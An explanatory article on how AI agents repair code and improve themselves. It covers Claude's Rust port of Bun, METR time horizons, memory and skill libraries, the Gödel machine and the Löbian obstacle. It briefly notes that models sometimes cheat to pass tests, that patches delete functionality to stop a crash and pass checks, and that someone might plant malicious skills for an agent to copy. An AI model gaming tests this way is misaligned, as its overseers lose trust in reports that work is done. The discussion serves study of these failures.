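Sumner first had Claude write a guide that mapped Zig patterns to Rust ones and try it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for bugs in it. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and they were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the program would free the same memory twice, even though the code compiled. Up to 64 instances worked at once.

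The test suite made the project feasible. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

Users and developers then found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line of Zig checked a condition with `assert`, and the check also registered a file for automatic reloading. Claude translated it with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version users receive. The registration disappeared along with the check, so reloading broke in some projects, though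 it still worked in debug builds, the versions developers use for testing.

Nineteen known regressions in about a million lines of new code is a good result, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But few projects have a test suite this thorough, or one that doesn't depend on the language the program is written in. Without it, Claude would have had few ways to detect errors in the translation.

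### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more general measure called the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

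The new tasks were overdue, because models could already do nearly all the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because there were too few long tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26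 models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks taking two minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore means much less than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

How far these horizons apply to everyday work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters derive from METR's chart and a general benchmark index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Internal work is messier and harder to check than a benchmark task, which probably explains much of the gap. Fixing a reproducible bug in a well-tested project is closer to METR's tasks than to open-ended research, so the benchmark figures are probably less misleading for repair than Naam's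 ratios suggest.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The main failure in program repair is a patch that passes every test without fixing the bug, or that fixes it and breaks something else. Each test checks only one or a few inputs, and the repair loop stops once every test passes. If Django's tests had tried only usernames in plain English letters, a patch that missed the second faulty line would have passed. A model can produce such a patch without cheating, although models sometimes cheat as well.

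How often a passing patch is wrong depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the tests. Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts at a bug are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass. Then 2 of every 7 passing patches, or about 29%, are wrong. On a harder bug, where only 0.5% of attempts are correct and 2% are still wrong but pass, 80% of passing patches are wrong. More attempts produce more passing patches without changing the share that is wrong.

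In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined GenProg's patches for a set of 105 bugs and found correct patches for only two of the bugs. Some of the other patches passed because the test scripts checked too little. For example, a script might check whether a program exited normally but not whether its output was right. Many of the patches deleted functionality, which is an easy way to stop a crash.

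Language models do much better, but the problem remains. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu studied patches that three leading agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran the developers' complete test suites, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on some input. Bug reports often leave details open, so a patch can behave differently from the human fix without being wrong, and the true share of wrong patches is below 29.6%.

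Software maintainers apply a stricter standard than automated tests. According to a summary of METR's research, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. It cites poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, so many of the rejected patches may have worked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents score substantially lower when a judge considers the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. These results measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. An agent's patch can have an error that the project's own tests would catch, have an error that no existing test covers, or be correct but too awkward for anyone to want to maintain.

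Better tests are the obvious remedy, and a second model that looks for faults can help, as it did with Bun. But neither is guaranteed to catch every fault, and both the reviewers and the test suite missed the `debug_assert!` mistake, which reached users.

### Why a perfect repairer can stay the same

An agent that fixes every bug correctly on the first try but keeps nothing from the work will approach the thousandth bug exactly as it approached the first. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that a correct patch establishes a result for one task but doesn't show that the agent learned anything. A failed repair may still produce a diagnosis worth keeping, if the agent has somewhere to store it.

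Bun shows how easily the two kinds of change mix. Early in the port, instances of Claude kept interfering with one another by running commands that hid or discarded uncommitted changes in their shared folder. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow, the program that coordinated the instances, to forbid those commands. The million lines of Rust were task code, but this small edit changed how the agents worked from then on. The task code later became part of the agent's software too, because Claude Code runs on Bun and has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in an installed copy of Claude Code. Claude had rewritten part of the software that runs Claude Code, but people chose the project, merged it and shipped it, so it is self-modification only if the "self" includes the company.

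An agent that rewrites its own harness needs the same skills: finding the relevant code, making an edit that doesn't break the rest, and reading test results. If it cannot reliably repair Django, it is unlikely to do better with its own source code, where a bad edit may also stop it from making the next one. Repair, however, starts from a bug report and usually a failing test. When the agent tries to improve a harness that already works, no failing test shows what to improve, so it has to choose a change and find a way to tell whether it helped.

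Current models seem weaker at that part. One task in METR's November 2026 update was to design new evaluations of AI models for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the results useful.

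## Memories, skills and tools that an agent writes for itself

The simplest way for an agent to carry something over from one task to the next is to write it down. The model and the control flow stay fixed, and only the stored assets S grow. Deleting a bad lesson from a text file is easy, but experiments from 2026 suggest that this doesn't always undo the damage.

### Reflexion and Voyager

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for agents that write their own memories, skills and tools. One of them is Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. Reflexion discards these reflections when the task ends, so it can't use what it learned from one bug to fix the next. It is also hard to tell how much of its improvement comes from the reflections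 and how much from simply trying again.

Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, plays the video game Minecraft and stores its skills as programs in a library that it keeps from task to task. A new skill can build on older ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could call one for collecting wood. Voyager stores a program only after the program has achieved its goal. It never checks whether a new skill makes it worse at other tasks, as Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*.

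### Repair experience in SWE-Exp

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Exp*, brought this kind of memory to software repair. Their system works in five steps:

1. An agent tries to fix a reported bug, and the system labels the attempt a success or a failure by checking it against the official fix.
2. A model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson in two parts: how to understand this kind of problem, and how to change the code safely.
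3. The system stores the lesson with an error type and a description of when such errors occur.
4. When a new bug arrives, the system finds the ten past bugs with the most similar descriptions, and a model picks the most useful lesson.
5. A model rewrites that lesson to fit the new bug.

In one Django bug, every checkbox in a group appeared ticked because the code for a single checkbox changed attributes that they all shared. Without a stored lesson, the agent patched the code for the group, which left the fault in place for anything else that used the checkbox. With a stored lesson about methods that change their inputs, the agent instead made the checkbox copy the attributes before changing them.

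With the model DeepSeek-V3, SWE-Exp solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified using one lesson per bug, 37.8% using none, 39.8% using two and 39.0% using four. These differences could all be luck, because a single agent's score varies between runs on this benchmark. When the researchers replaced the lessons with raw examples, each a past bug report and its official fix, the score fell to 36.0%. This suggests that old solutions help the agent little until general lessons have been drawn from them.

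The lessons came from the same benchmark as the test. To prevent leaks, the system ignored lessons from later bugs in the same project. But the model that wrote the lessons could see the official fixes, which an agent in real use would have only after someone had solved the problem.

### A lesson in the wrong project

Zhou and colleagues write a stored memory as mᵢ = (vᵢ, eᵢ, Ωᵢ), where v is the lesson, e is the evidence for it, and Ω (omega) is the set of conditions under which it applies. When the agent faces a situation x, it retrieves

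R(x) = Topₖ { mᵢ ∈ M : Ωᵢ(x) = 1 }, ranked by r(mᵢ, x)

In words: take the memories in M whose conditions hold in this situation, rank them by relevance r, and return the best k.

The conditions matter because a lesson can look highly relevant and still be wrong. Suppose an agent has fixed the Django username bug and stored the lesson "end username patterns with `\Z`, not `$`". It then moves to a JavaScript project whose sign-up page rejects names with hyphens. The pattern there is `^[\w.@+]+$`, and the right fix is to add a hyphen inside the brackets. The memory holds three lessons, with relevance scores made up for this example:

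| Lesson | Applies to | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| End username patterns with `\Z`, not `$` | Python code | 0.9 |
| The server and the web page each have a copy of the username pattern | This project | 0.7 |
| Start the database before running the tests | This project | 0.2 |

If the agent retrieves only one lesson and ignores the conditions, it gets the first lesson. It adds the hyphen, follows the lesson, and writes `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. But in an ordinary JavaScript pattern, `\Z` means the letter Z. The sign-up page now rejects "anna-maria", which has no Z, and accepts "annaZ" followed by anything, because the pattern no longer marks the end of the name. The `$` wasn't a problem, since in JavaScript it doesn't match before a final line break unless the programmer turns on multi-line matching.

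When the conditions are applied, Ω = 0 for the first lesson and the agent retrieves the second, which is to fix both copies. Conditions can also be too narrow. If the agent had recorded "applies to Django" as the condition, it would never retrieve the lesson for another Python project with the same bug.

Correcting such a record is the last step in the cycle. Zhou and colleagues write the updated memory as

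M̃ₜ₊₁ = (Mₜ \ Dₜ) ∪ Wₜ

where D is the set of entries to remove and W the set of new or rewritten ones. A memory can therefore improve while getting smaller. Their survey lists deletion as a documented feature of only some systems, and SWE-Exp isn't one of them.

### CTIM-Rover and distracting memories

CTIM-Rover, the repair agent that gained nothing from its memories, puts all its lessons into the prompt at the start of each task. Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025), in *From Knowledge to Noise*, distilled these lessons from 236 successful repairs. In one version, they also gave the agent the record of a similar past repair when they had one. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the original agent solved 42%, the agent with lessons and past repairs 40%, and the agent with lessons alone 31%. The first two scores differ by one task, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large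 benefit than for harm.

Two of the failures suggest how a harmless note might mislead a model. On one Django bug, the agent found the function that needed fixing, `to_python`, but then investigated another, `clean`. A stored note about a different part of Django included the word "clean", and when the researchers deleted the note, the agent solved the task. On another bug, the agent failed to search for `FIXTURE_DIRS`, a name that appeared in the bug report. None of the stored lessons contained a name in capitals, so the researchers added the line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA", and the agent succeeded.

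They conclude that the wording of the memory biases the agent's first steps. Luck could also explain the result, since they report only one retry in each case. If they are right, conditions of use would not have been enough to prevent the first failure. The note and the bug both came from Django, so checking that the project matched would not have excluded the note. The system would also have had to judge whether the note was about the right part of the code.

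### Tools written during a task

Live-SWE-agent avoids most of these problems by discarding its tools after each task. It receives instructions on how to write a Python script and call it from the command line, along with a request to write at least a simple editing tool. It writes other tools to suit the bug. For a project written in Go, it wrote a script that finds definitions and every reference to a name, and solved a problem that the previous best agent had not.

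Xia and colleagues built it on mini-SWE-agent, so the two agents differ mainly in the instructions about tools. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 |

Each gain is modest, but all four models improved, and the extra cost was at most 12 cents per task. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of tasks, against 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has hand-built tools and nearly 7,000 lines of code. Self-made tools seem to do about as well as tools that people designed, though the difference is too small to show that they are better.

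It is less clear that the tools themselves produce the gain. On a sample of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without making tools, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned tools, and 76% when a reminder followed every step. Yet the reminder only raised the number of tools from 2.9 to 3.3 per task. Xia and colleagues think the reminder led to tools better suited to the bug. Another possible explanation is that stopping to reflect after every step helps even if the agent builds nothing, but they did not test reflection without tools.

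With the same instructions, the score of a weak model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the sample, because the model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Because Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each bug, nothing it learns on one bug helps with the next, and it has to write another editing tool every time. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful tools as skills, which would give the agent a growing library to manage.

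### Why skill libraries decay

A larger library makes it harder to pick the right skill. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model chose correctly 92% of the time with 64 skills to choose from, 78% with 128, and 64% with 256. Organising the skills into a hierarchy delays the decline.

Shang and colleagues studied how an agent's skill library grew over five rounds. The agent worked through 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work, and wrote new skills after each round. One version kept every skill. The other tested each skill on 14 separate tasks and rejected it if the agent's score fell. It also checked each skill's format, had a model look for invented facts and contradictions, and finally kept only skills that improved the collection as a whole.

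| Round | Skills kept without screening | Tasks solved | Skills kept with screening | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The researchers then identified eight harmful skills in the unscreened library and deleted them, but the score rose only from 50% to 52%. They argue that the errors had spread to other skills, because the model sees its old skills when it writes new ones and copies their mistakes. For example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, the standard version-control program, had led to two more, on merging and rebasing. Both remained after the deletion, and the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks. Removing the eight skills and all the skills derived from them recovered about half of the loss.

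Inherited mistakes may not explain all of the loss. The harness put the entire library into the prompt, so the model still had 171 skills to read after the deletion, and crowding alone could explain much of the remaining loss. The evidence is also thin, because the fall from 62% to 50% amounts to six tasks, and the agent had written its skills from those same tasks. On 200 short command-line problems from another benchmark, the unscreened library still helped. The agent scored 65.5% with it, 69.0% with the screened library, and 57.5% with three general skills written by hand.

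Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, try to control decay by retiring skills that fail too often in use. They start from results on the SkillsBench benchmark, where skills written by people raised agents' scores by 16.2 points and skills written by models brought no improvement. They attribute this gap more to poor upkeep than to poor writing. Their system, Ratchet, keeps at most 50 active skills and follows a fixed guide when writing new ones. Once a skill has been used at least 100 times, Ratchet retires it if failures outnumber successes by at least 10% of the uses.

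Ratchet was tested on short Python problems that Claude Opus 4.7 did not solve reliably. The share of 40 held-out problems solved rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds. When the system wrote skills but never showed them to the model, the score barely changed. Without the writing guide, the gain shrank from 32.8 points to 18.7. The longer paper, *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), also reports a peak gain of 22 points on SWE-bench Verified, though picking the best of 20 rounds inflates that figure.

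Retiring skills too quickly produced worse results than having no skills. When Ratchet judged skills after only 20 uses and retired those that had not succeeded more often than they failed, the library shrank to two skills and the score ended 1.9 points below where it started. The researchers attribute the drop to judging skills on too little evidence, but the rule is also flawed because it counts successes rather than improvement. On problems that the model solves 26% of the time, a skill that raises the rate to 40% is valuable, yet it fails more often than it succeeds, so even the version of the rule that waits for more uses would retire it.

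The experiments also don't show that a size limit is necessary. Doubling it to 100 skills left the average gain almost unchanged, and the researchers never ran Ratchet without a limit.

Individual skills can also get worse. In *SKILL-KD* (2026), a model kept revising a rule for reading numbers from documents as new cases came in. The rule was first to keep units such as "mg", then to drop units that the question already mentioned, and then it changed again for currencies. A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, and some of the rules were about particular cells in old spreadsheets.

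A skill can also become wrong without any edit, when a software package or online service it mentions changes. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) turn a skill's assumptions about these packages and services into automatic checks. In tests with known changes, the best version caught 76% of the outdated skills and raised no false alarms.

### Files that deployed agents edit

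Most commercial agents that keep anything from past work change only files of this kind. They differ in when the user can review the changes. Gemini CLI asks before saving them, while Claude Code saves its notes and leaves the user to correct them afterwards.

Approval can also come from ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that turns comments programmers accepted during code review into standing instructions and a checklist for the agent. The agent kept these corrections from one session to the next, but the trial covered few sessions and had no comparison group. Adapting an agent to one person may not help much. In another study they cite, skills based on individual developers' preferences brought small, inconsistent gains, and general skills pooled from many developers did better.

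Asking the user first is safer when a mistake could spread into later skills, or when someone might have planted a malicious skill for the agent to copy. A programmer who reads "end username patterns with `\Z`" may well notice that the advice holds only for Python. But few people would guess that the word "clean" in a sensible note could send the agent to the wrong function, and a skill that was correct when the user approved it can be out of date a month later. Catching these problems takes repeated tests with and without the stored material, and most users lack the tasks and time to run them.

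## Rewriting only with a proof of benefit: the Gödel machine

A new skill or tool that does well on the tasks used to test it may do worse on others. The Gödel machine has a stricter standard than testing and changes its own code only after it has proved, from axioms about itself and its surroundings, that the change will bring more reward than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber published the design in 2003 in a paper that contains theorems but no experiments. He named the machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 built formal statements that refer to themselves.

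### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on an ordinary computer for a lifetime of T time steps. Its software, p, initially consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher. The solver can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher runs alongside the solver and looks for worthwhile rewrites of p. A rewrite may change any part of p, including the searcher.

A utility function defines what counts as worthwhile. The usual choice is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

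u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed from τ = now to τ = T

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. E_μ is the expected value, given a probability distribution μ for how the surroundings will react. The utility accounts for computation time, including the time spent searching for proofs.

The searcher also needs axioms to reason from. Besides standard mathematics, Schmidhuber lists several kinds:

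| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The counter that points to the next instruction rises by one each step, unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11" |
| Environment | The surroundings follow some computable probability distribution |
| Initial software | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010 |
| Goal | The utility formula above |

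The program p can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

### One cycle

Imagine a machine that lives for 1,000,000 steps and earns a point each time it presses a lever. The lever works at most once every five steps, and the machine's solver presses it only once every ten. The searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. Shortly before step 200,000, one of them goes through this cycle:

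1. `get-axiom` adds an axiom to the proof, such as the limit on how often the lever works.
2. `apply-rule` derives a new line from two earlier lines by a rule of logic. The technique repeats these two instructions many times.
3. `set-switchprog` stores a candidate rewrite, called switchprog. In this case, switchprog spends 1,000 steps replacing all of p with a solver that presses every five steps.
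4. `check` tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which is a statement that switching at some time t₁ is better than not switching. If it is, and t₁ has not yet passed, `check` changes a stored bit, switchbit, from 0 to 1. It waits until t₁ is over and then starts switchprog.
5. switchprog carries out the rewrite. It can overwrite everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

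None of the instructions can add an invalid line to a proof, so a finished proof needs no further checking. Another instruction adds a line stating what part of the memory currently contains, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

The target theorem has the form

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

In words, the machine can expect more reward if it starts switchprog at time t₁ than if it lets p carry on.

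### Why a proved switch beats waiting

If p keeps running, the searcher also keeps running and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of every later rewrite the searcher would find.

With t₁ at step 200,000, switching earns the lever machine (800,000 − 1,000) / 5 = 159,800 points. The old solver would earn 80,000, but showing that switching beats this is not enough to prove the target theorem. If the searcher would find another rewrite within the next 2,000 steps, and that rewrite installed almost instantly, waiting for it would earn more than 159,800 points, because the time saved on installation would outweigh the slower pressing in the meantime. The proof has to rule this out, perhaps by showing from the searcher's code that it cannot finish another proof so soon.

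Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any switch that follows a proof of the target theorem has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine therefore never switches for a small gain when waiting would bring a larger one. Later rewrites need no separate guarantee, because if the new code would go on to rewrite itself badly, the reward from switching would be lower and the proof would fail.

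A switch is "globally optimal" only compared with whatever this particular searcher would otherwise find, which may be far from the best possible program. The theorem also depends entirely on the axioms. If they are inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, including that it should erase itself. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, if the lever jams when pressed every five steps and no axiom covers jamming, the proof is valid but the machine loses most of its income. A badly chosen utility function is just as dangerous, and the machine can replace it only if the replacement is better by the old function's standard.

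### Improvements out of reach

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these statements may be that a particular rewrite is useful, and the machine has to ignore those rewrites because it can't prove their benefit.

Time is a more practical limit. The searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time, and longer techniques get smaller shares. Suppose techniques are built from eight possible instructions. One that is 20 instructions long would get a share of about 8⁻²⁰, or one part in 10¹⁸. If it needed just one second of computing, the search could take more than thirty billion years to finish running it. Schmidhuber proves that this slowdown does not grow with the difficulty of the task, and points out that the machine can reduce the slowdown by rewriting its searcher, though it has to find the first such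 rewrite at the original speed. He leaves open which useful theorems designers should supply at the start to shorten the search.

True axioms about the real world are also hard to write. Schmidhuber replies that axioms can express uncertainty through probabilities, and that small changes may need only simple proofs. In his example, an agent's fridge is empty at 8:00 pm and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should leave now without first working out the best route. Even this proof relies on axioms about opening hours and the effects of going hungry.

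He also argues that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. That is too strong, since engineers often keep a change because it did well in tests, without proof. A Gödel machine could run such tests too, but it would first have to prove that running them and acting on the results would raise its expected reward.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about what programs compute, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof that is easy to adapt to rewrites. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a rewrite is an improvement. For any program M, we could build a rewrite that runs M and then, if M finishes, behaves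 like a known improvement. This rewrite is an improvement only if M finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem allows a checker that sometimes returns "not proved". If M counts to ten and stops, a Gödel machine can prove that M finishes and accept the rewrite. If M searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, the machine rejects the rewrite, even though it may be good. As long as the axioms are true, the only mistake this kind of checker can make is to reject a good change.

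Schmidhuber considers Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pairs of an agent and a proposed modification, and also finds that the solution is to limit the evaluation and the number of proposals. These limits make the question answerable in principle, though checking every case could still take far too long.

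### The Löbian obstacle

The lever machine's rewrite deletes the proof searcher, which ends its self-improvement. A machine that wants to keep improving needs a successor that also acts on proofs, and this leads to a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called the Löbian obstacle. They developed the work partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The problem arises as follows:

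1. The old version acts only on proofs in some theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It considers installing a new version that also acts only on proofs in T.
2. The old version cannot work out all the new version's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that they will be good.
3. The obvious argument is that the new version will act only when T proves the action is good, and that whatever T proves is true.
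4. To use this argument, the old version has to prove within T that □φ → φ for every statement φ. The symbol □φ means "T proves φ".
5. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. The formula then amounts to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. But Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
6. Löb's theorem, from 1955, goes further. T can prove □φ → φ only for those φ that it can already prove. The general argument therefore fails for exactly the actions that the old version cannot prove good by itself.

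As a result, the old version cannot approve even an obviously safe successor. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the obstacle affects both options the Gödel machine compares, switching to a successor and carrying on as it is. The machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory, T, will choose well. It also cannot prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on, because it cannot rule out that T is inconsistent. If T were inconsistent, the existing searcher might "prove" any target theorem and could happen upon the best possible rewrite.

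The global optimality theorem is still true, since it covers only switches that the machine has proved worthwhile. However, there may be far fewer such proofs than Schmidhuber expected. For example, he suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs faster is useful only if the theorems are true, and the machine cannot prove in general that they are.

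Simply adding the missing assumption to T makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show the danger with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button at some point. The agent could reason that waiting is safe because its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so the button stays unpressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

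Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle, and each has a cost:

- Each version can use a weaker theory than the one before. If T₁ is ZFC plus the assumption that whatever ZFC proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on, then an agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites it has only ZFC left and cannot approve another.
- An infinite sequence of theories can avoid this countdown if each one vouches only for statements of a limited form, such as "up to any time t, the AI does not destroy the world". This allows an unlimited number of rewrites in the simplified model that Fallenstein and Soares use, but they could not carry the result over to Gödel machines.
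- The machine can restrict what its successor does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor only prove theorems and not act, which could mean barring the machine from rewriting certain parts of its code.
- The agent can use probabilities instead of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares note that one early system of this kind ran into the procrastination paradox again. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility do keep their properties from one version to the next.
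- The logic itself can change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that do not.

None of these lets a Gödel machine approve an unlimited series of successors that all use the machine's full theory. Restricting what the machine may rewrite is the easiest to implement, but it gives up Schmidhuber's aim of letting the machine rewrite any part of its software.

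### What rewriting alone cannot add

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that even a program that can rewrite all of itself cannot compute everything. Let R be the outside information an agent can consult, such as a database or a teacher, and let C(R) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to R can solve. However often the agent rewrites itself, any problem it ends up solving was already in C(R), because one fixed program can simulate the whole process step by step, treating the agent's code and its method of improvement as data.

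The result puts no limit on practical progress, because C(R) ignores speed and memory. An agent can become enormously faster and more useful without leaving the class. Lu's results about when an agent can safely stop consulting its teacher matter more for self-modification, because they show what testing leaves unsettled. Suppose an agent is learning a rule about whole numbers written in binary, and the teacher's answers are 0 for the number 3, 1 for 5 and 1 for 6. Two of the rules that fit are:

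- Answer 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1.
- Answer 1 if the third digit from the end is 1.

The rules agree on all three tests but give different answers for the number 1. If the agent knows in advance that the rule only checks whether the number of 1s among some of the last three digits is odd, then asking about 3, 5 and 1 determines the answer for every number. Without that knowledge, passing any number of tests leaves other rules possible.

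In Lu's simulations of larger versions of this problem, agents that knew the structure needed 12 answers on average and always found the exact rule. In one setting, a method that stopped once the agent's predictions had settled used about 27 answers, and in 193 of 600 runs it stopped with an error rate above 2%. A statistical test avoided such mistakes but used more than 1,000 answers on average and failed to approve the agent in 12% of runs. Lu notes that a better statistical method could need fewer answers.

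Structural knowledge is therefore very valuable, but Lu proves that no general procedure can extract it from arbitrary code. The argument again relies on the fact that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. A proof is easy for some programs, as with the three digits, but for others somebody has to supply the knowledge from outside, as with the Gödel machine's axioms.

### Proofs written by AI

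Schmidhuber's proof searcher tries proof techniques almost blindly. By late 2026, AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs in research-level mathematics, so finding proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2003. The proofs can also come from an untrusted model, as long as the proof checker is reliable.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes building self-modifying systems this way. A person, a language model or a search program suggests a change along with a proof, and a small checker accepts the change only if the proof is valid. In the paper's working example, a program can alter the interpreter that runs it. Normally `(2 3 4)` has no meaning because 2 is not a function, but one change makes it multiply the three numbers and return 24. A proof verified by the proof checker Lean shows that this change preserves existing behaviour, so `(+ 1 2)`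 still returns 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

This guarantees only that the change does no damage of a particular kind, whereas the Gödel machine guarantees higher utility. The edit tool that changed both `timeout = 30` lines shows how large the difference can be. A language model could probably prove that a patched tool makes no edit when it finds more than one match. Proving that the patch will help the agent fix more bugs is much harder, because that depends on how the model responds to the new error message and on which bugs people will bring to it. The model's weights are known, so a machine could in principle calculate each response, but in practice the way to find out is to run the model. The machine would also have no axioms describing which bugs people will report in the future.

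Better theorem provers do not supply these missing facts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts its design for a self-improving program to match the Gödel machine, and to do so it has to add two things from outside, the axioms and the utility function. AI-written proofs therefore make it more practical to guarantee specific properties of a rewrite, but proving that the rewrite is beneficial overall still requires axioms that nobody knows how to write.

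One response is to replace the proof with tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep some of the original rigour by accepting a change only when separate evidence shows an improvement, and by limiting the risk of error across the series of changes. Stricter limits let fewer harmful changes through, but also reject more useful ones or require more testing.

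## Agents that rewrite their own program and test the result

Testing a rewrite is much easier than proving it will help. The agent changes its harness, which is the code around the model, then tries the new version on some tasks and looks at the score. The model stays frozen, so any gain has to come from the harness.

### Gödel Agent

An early system of this kind changes its code while the code is running. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, used a feature of Python that lets a program replace its own functions in memory, so the agent carries on with the new version without a restart. Earlier systems usually had a fixed improver that adjusted a separate task-solving program. Here the improver can also change itself:

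πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

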